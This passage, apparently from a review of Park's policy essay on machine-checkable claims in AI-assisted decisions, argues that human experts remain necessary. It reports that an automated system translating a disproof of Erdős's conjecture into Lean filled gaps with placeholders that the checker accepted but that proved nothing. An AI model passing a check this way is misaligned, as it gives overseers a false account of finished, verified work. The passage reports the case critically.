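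Park would require AI systems to state the claims that an important decision depends on in a form that a machine can check. He concedes that a valid proof can rest on false premises or answer a badly chosen question. He also explains why experts will still be needed. When one team had an automated system translate the disproof of Erdős's conjecture into Lean, Lean's libraries lacked the necessary number theory, and the system filled the gap with placeholders that the checker accepted although they proved nothing. Another team completed a version only by assuming the two deepest results it needed.

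Park's policy essay doesn't show that a smaller mathematics profession would miss more errors. Better tools might let fewer people check more. Training mathematicians also wouldn't help much with checking claims about a drug or an economy, which requires people who know those subjects. But his examples support the narrower point that somebody has to notice when a machine has passed a check without doing what the check was for. The Lean program accepted the placeholders, and people who knew what the theorem required had to spot that they were empty.
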